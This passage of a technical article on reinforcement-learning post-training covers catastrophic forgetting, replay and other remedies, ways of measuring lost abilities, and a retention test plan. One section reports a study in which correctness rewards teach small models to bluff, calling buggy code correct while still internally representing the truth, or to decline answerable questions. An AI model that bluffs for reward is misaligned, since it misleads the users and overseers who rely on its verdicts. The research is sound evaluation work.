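The original order produced more unrecovered loss in all six pairings of model and task, and a lower pass@64 in five. Some of the fall in pass@k that other researchers have seen after RL may therefore come from the order in which a model trains on its own solutions. The original order also produced larger attained gains in every case and a better pass@1 on logic puzzles. Forgetting was similar when the team kept groups in which every response was correct, so the disappearance of solved problems from training can't fully explain it.

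A trainer can't shuffle responses that the model hasn't written yet, but can store its correct responses and keep training on them, which is called replay. Shen and colleagues added a term to GRPO that raises the probability of stored responses, with a weight of 0.1. They favour problems the model rarely solves, so a problem last solved in one of eight attempts gets seven times the priority of one solved in seven of eight. After a problem is used, its priority drops to zero and recovers over one pass through the data.

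| Model and task | Unrecovered loss, standard → replay | Pass@1, standard → replay | Pass@64, standard → replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, maths | 17.5 → 4.5 | 34.4 → 41.3 | 68.8 → 75.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, maths | 7.7 → 1.7 | 19.7 → 19.9 | 42.7 → 57.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, code | 9.1 → 6.6 | 60.5 → 59.6 | 69.8 → 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter arithmetic | 0.2 → 1.7 | 31.8 → 58.6 | 31.8 → 59.4 |

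With standard RL, the 8B model gained 28.2 points and lost 17.5 of them. With replay, it gained only 22.1 points but kept most of them. Pass@64 improved in all eight pairings tested. Pass@1 improved in seven, though sometimes by very little.

Letter arithmetic, in which the model works out which digit each letter stands for, shows how forgetting can stop a model from learning. Under standard RL, the model largely stopped improving within 150 steps, and the share of groups with both correct and incorrect responses fell towards zero. It had almost no unrecovered loss because it had learned so little. Once it had forgotten how to solve a problem, it produced no correct responses to relearn from, but stored solutions let it recover.

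Replay also allowed higher learning rates. On maths, standard RL collapsed at learning rates of 0.000003 and 0.000006, and a KL penalty didn't reliably prevent this, but runs with replay kept improving. The largest model in these experiments has 8 billion parameters. The tests cover the same subjects as the training, so they don't show whether replay would protect other abilities, such as chat, during maths training.

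### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Stored good responses for each skill | Extra training tokens, and often smaller gains |
| KL penalty on new prompts | A frozen reference model | Resists the intended change and may miss losses elsewhere |
| KL penalty on old prompts | Old prompts and the old model | Extra sampling and computation |
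| Protected weights | Checkpoints from before and after each earlier task | Covers only tasks with both checkpoints |
| Low-rank adapters | A way to choose the adapter for each request | A wrong choice gives the wrong behaviour |
| Choosing the order | Trial runs | The best order varies between models |
| Distillation from earlier checkpoints | Prompts for each old skill and a good teacher | Another training stage |

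The KL penalty is the easiest to add, and it works best when the starting checkpoint is already good at the task. In the experiments on single runs, it preserved most of the coding model's pass@64, which had started near its ceiling, but it did worse than replay on maths. The penalty can protect only what the reference model could do, while replay also protects solutions the model has found since.

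CPO, the method with the smallest loss on the five image tasks, needs no old data. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and then penalises further movement in them. Protecting these weights gave a final average of 67.3%, while protecting a random set of the same size gave 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO's 55.9%. CPO's penalty is proportional to the size of each movement, which keeps most protected weights almost still. A penalty on the squared movement, which allows many small changes, reached only 57.4%.

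CPO starts with no protected weights, so the first new task trained on a released model can overwrite anything the developer taught it. If the developer has published an earlier checkpoint, comparing it with the released model could identify an initial set of weights to protect, but the CPO experiments don't test this.

A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. Instead of changing a weight matrix W, the trainer learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Switching the adapter off restores the starting checkpoint exactly. While it is on, it can still change answers to unrelated questions, so it protects other abilities only if it is used just for the tasks it was trained for. *ACLArena* (Wang et al.) proposes a round of SFT on responses from specialist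 models, followed by training separate adapters with RL for different tasks and adding a router that selects among them.

Task order hardly matters when training adds only one narrow behaviour. The released model is more useful for limiting forgetting. Before training, it can write responses to a wide range of ordinary prompts, and the trainer can keep the good ones for replay. It can also act as the teacher in a short distillation stage afterwards, which needs prompts but no correct answers or rewards. Shen and colleagues replayed only solutions to the training problems, so using replay to protect other skills goes beyond what they tested.

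The prompts used for replay or distillation should cover abilities worth keeping and leave out situations where the new behaviour should appear. For example, if the aim is a model that admits its mistakes, replaying responses that include confident wrong answers will teach the old behaviour again. Distillation from the released model has the same problem.

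## Measuring what else the training changed

Even with replay or distillation, a trainer has to check which abilities survived. Trainers usually compare average benchmark scores from before and after training, but this can miss large losses. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right before training. Afterwards it gets 100 of those wrong, but gets 100 others right that it used to miss. It still scores 70%, although it has lost one in seven of its correct answers. If the lost answers were about medicine and the new ones about algebra, anyone using the model for medicine is worse off.

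### Counting the answers that change

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) counted such changes on about 100 sets of questions. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair made up of a model before and after some stage of training.

Most of the tests were multiple-choice, so some changes come from guessing. If a model guesses at random among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it makes one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones. With an accuracy of a, it therefore gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions right by luck. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers that go from right to wrong by chance as

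$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

and subtract it from the observed share. With four options and the numbers above, this is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, so the estimate of real forgetting is 7% instead of 10%.

The correction may be too small because it treats the questions the model gets wrong after training as unrelated to those it was guessing on before, when many of them will be the same. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions by knowing 60% of the answers and guessing the rest. If training changed nothing and the model guessed afresh each time, 0.4 × ¼ × ¾, or 7.5%, of all answers would go from right to wrong. But if it made the same guesses both times, no answers would change. Running the starting checkpoint twice with different random seeds avoids both assumptions, because any changes between those two runs must be noise. Harmon and colleagues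 did check their measure against one that counts only answers on which two seeds agree, and the two were highly correlated.

The table gives some of their results after the correction, as percentages of all questions.

| Model and starting checkpoint | New training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, from its base model | Instruction tuning | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| OpenThinker-7B, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT on worked reasoning | 12.6 | 7.7 |
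| Nemotron Code Reasoning 14B, from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | SFT on code | 14.9 | 5.8 |
| INTELLECT-2 (32B), from QwQ-32B | RL | 1.3 | 1.4 |

In the first row, the gains and losses nearly cancel out overall but not within subjects. In maths, the model gained 17.8% and lost 6.2%, while in general knowledge it gained 5.1% and lost 23.4%.

INTELLECT-2, the clearest case of continued RL in the table, forgot very little. But it also improved very little on the maths it was trained for, so this is weak evidence that RL protects other abilities. Across all their reasoning models, Harmon and colleagues found no consistent difference in forgetting between RL and SFT. Those models also differed in size, data and starting checkpoint, so this doesn't contradict the controlled experiments in which RL caused less forgetting. Models trained on a narrow range of subjects generally forgot more than those trained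 on a mixture.

### Lost ability or lost format

Some apparent forgetting is only a change in how the model presents its answers. Harmon and colleagues found that some coding models stored the right answer in a variable and printed it, which the checking program didn't recognise. When they used another language model to extract the answers, the worst results improved but the overall trends stayed the same.

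Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the difference more directly in *ZeroVLN*. They used 200 steps of RL to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a post-trained vision-language model, to guide a simulated robot through buildings. The model gave instructions in ordinary language to a small network that controlled the robot's movements. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same navigation episodes with two SFT methods. NaVILA teaches the model to write numerical movement commands, and DualVLN teaches it to pick a target point in the image.

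On 12 tests of visual and spatial understanding, the RL version scored almost the same as the original, while both SFT versions scored zero. In one example, the SFT versions gave navigation commands when asked which object was nearest. Scores of zero suggest a format problem, because even random guessing would do better on multiple-choice questions.

To keep answer format from affecting the scores, the team used 100 multiple-choice questions from each of seven benchmarks. They started the model's response with "Answer:" and read the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. They counted the option letter with the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would have written something else.

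| Model | Written answers, 12 tests | Most probable option, 700 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.47% | 62.86% |
| After RL | 59.16% | 62.00% |
| After SFT (NaVILA) | 0% | 40.00% |
| After SFT (DualVLN) | 0% | 36.43% |
| Random guessing | – | 32.48% |

The SFT models had therefore lost more than the habit of answering in the right format. NaVILA's score is still about four standard errors above chance, so some of the ability remained. The rest may also remain, because a model could still recognise the objects in a picture but no longer connect them with an option letter. A few worked examples in the prompt might restore some of it.

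The comparison also reflects a difference in output as well as training method, because the RL version could keep using ordinary language while the SFT versions had to learn a new kind of output. The RL version's average held steady, but its scores fell on two tests of pointing to places in an image, from 43% to 38% on one and from 42.9% to 39.0% on the other. Both tests are small, so the drops probably amount to about five and three questions, respectively.

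### How a correctness reward can teach bluffing

A model can keep its abilities and become less honest about what it knows. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when this happens. In one task, a model reads a Python function and decides whether it is correct. If the model says the function has a bug, it must give an input that makes the function fail, which a program then checks. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the model gets a fixed reward, b, whenever it says "correct". It gets r for a valid failing input and nothing for an invalid one. The model can therefore bluff by calling a buggy function correct, and it will always receive b.

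If the model finds a valid failing input with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. The simplest prediction is that RL teaches bluffing when b is greater than pr, and that honesty survives when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

One of the models, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, started with p = 0.735. If the reward is 1 for a valid failing input and 0.8 for "correct", the ratio is 0.92 and the model should learn to bluff. If the reward for "correct" is 0.5, the ratio is 1.47 and the model should stay honest.

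They tested this prediction in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, two code models and grade-school maths problems that the model could decline to answer. The models had between 1.5 and about 4 billion parameters. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, and in six of the seven conditions they found a ratio below 1 at which every run collapsed.

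When the ratio is just below 1, the outcome depends on whether the model improves quickly enough. On the easier logic puzzles, where the ratio started at 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Meanwhile, the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which took the ratio above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov also tested a reward given to honest attempts at random, with the same average value at the start. Better attempts then received no extra reward, and all four runs collapsed.

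Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily caused a different problem. At a ratio of 3, the two code models learned to report bugs in 93% and 87% of the faulty programs, but they called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before RL. Updates on the faulty programs had also shifted the models' verdicts on the correct ones. On a test containing only faulty programs, this would have looked like a large improvement.

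The same calculation applies to a model that may say "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if λ is less than p/(1 − p). For a model that is right 70% of the time, the limit is about 2.3. With a much larger penalty, RL teaches the model to decline questions it could have answered.

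An ordinary accuracy test doesn't show whether a model that bluffs has lost the knowledge or only stopped reporting it. Before RL, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe on the easier logic puzzles to predict from the model's activations whether a conclusion followed from the given facts. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten collapsed models, where it ranked a conclusion that followed above one that didn't 92% to 99% of the time. The models still represented the difference, although they now answered that nearly every conclusion followed.

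The models are small, and most had SFT on the task before RL. The team also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold. So a ratio above 1 is a sensible starting point for a reward, but honesty on both kinds of case still needs testing during the run.

### Problems unlike the training set

A model can also keep its score on familiar questions and do badly on unusual ones. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both trained with GRPO on maths, on problems that replaced a familiar rule with a new one. One problem changed the rule for counting a number's divisors. For 12, which is 2² × 3, the usual rule multiplies (2 + 1) by (1 + 1) to give 6. The new rule added them to give 5, but the model still answered 6. The 7B model scored 41.2% on such problems and 74.8% on ordinary ones, while the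 3B model scored 36.0% and 64.2%.

The team didn't report how the models scored on the altered problems before RL, so RL may not have caused the failures. A model could easily have learned during pretraining to use the standard rule. Another language model wrote the altered problems and their solutions, and human checkers judged about 5% of a sample of 50 to be unsolvable.

Their other test does include the starting checkpoints. They trained each model on 2,000 maths problems with similar content, then tested it on five sets of 80 problems that were increasingly different from the training problems. The table gives the change from each model's score before this training, in percentage points.

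| Model | Most similar | 2 | 3 | 4 | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Each set has 80 problems, so the losses in the last column are only three problems for one model and two for the other, and could easily be due to chance. The steady decline in both models is better evidence that the gain shrinks on problems less similar to the training problems than that RL made the models worse.

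### Showing that an ability survived

A test with few questions will rarely find a significant difference after RL, even if the loss is large, yet trainers often report no significant difference and conclude that the model kept the ability. To show retention, a trainer has to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and then show that the real loss is probably smaller. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and the largest acceptable loss is its margin.

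Let g be the share of questions that go from wrong to right, ℓ the share that go from right to wrong, and n the number of questions. With a margin of δ, the model passes if

$$(g-\ell)-1.645\sqrt{\frac{g+\ell-(g-\ell)^2}{n}}>-\delta.$$

The left side is the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy.

The navigation model answered 434 of 700 questions correctly after RL, down from 440 before. Huang and colleagues don't report how many individual answers changed. If 32 became correct and 38 became incorrect, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.47, so the difference wouldn't be significant. But the lower end of the interval would be −2.8 points, which doesn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The model would therefore pass with a margin of 3 points but fail with a margin of 2.

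If training really leaves accuracy unchanged, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\,(g+\ell)}{\delta^2}.$$

If 10% of answers change and the margin is 2 points, the test needs about 1,540 questions. If the model's true accuracy falls by half a point, it needs about 2,740, because the true loss is closer to the margin. Suppose a trainer uses 1,600 questions and finds that 78 answers went from wrong to right and 86 from right to wrong. The change is −0.5 points and the lower end of the interval is −1.8, which is within the margin, so the model passes.

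The margin for an acceptable loss should depend on how much harm the loss would do. A two-point drop may be acceptable on a trivia test but far too large on a test of refusing dangerous requests. The comparison also needs several training runs, as it does on the target task.

If a model has to pass tests of several abilities, each test can keep the same threshold, but passing all of them is harder. With five independent tests and an 80% chance of passing each, a model that has lost nothing passes all five only about a third of the time. Raising its chance of passing all five to 80% takes about 2,800 questions per test. A passing average doesn't rule out a large loss in one subject, so subjects that matter need their own margins.

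### A retention test plan

Take the earlier example of a team that trains a model to write "not found" when a document doesn't contain the answer. A compact plan could cover six areas:

| Area | Prompts | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Documents with the answer removed | How often the model writes "not found" |
| Over-application | Complete documents, and ordinary questions with no document | How often it wrongly writes "not found" |
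| General ability | Knowledge, maths, code, instructions, chat and the languages users need | Answers gained and lost in each subject |
| Honesty | Questions that the starting checkpoint usually gets right, and ones it usually gets wrong | Confident wrong answers, and needless claims not to know |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | Harmful requests answered, and harmless ones refused |
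| Diversity | Open-ended prompts and hard problems, with at least 32 responses to each | Number of distinct responses, and pass@k on the problems |

Before training, the team fixes the prompts, sampling settings and margins, and runs the starting checkpoint twice to measure how many answers change by chance. Some prompts should come from sources unlike the training data, and a few should state an unusual rule that the model has to follow. For the tests of over-application and refusals, the team should report results separately for each kind of prompt, because a single average could hide the fact that a model refuses everything.

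If a score falls after training, the team first reads a sample of the answers that were right before and are now wrong. It can then rerun the multiple-choice questions, scoring them by the probability the model assigns to each option, and rerun the other questions with a few worked examples in the prompt. If the score recovers, the drop was mostly a formatting problem. If it doesn't, the team can include prompts that exercise the lost ability in replay or distillation, or return to an earlier checkpoint from the run.

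The team should also read about a hundred of both versions' responses to ordinary requests, without knowing which version wrote each one. That may reveal a change in tone, length or willingness to disagree that nobody thought to test for.
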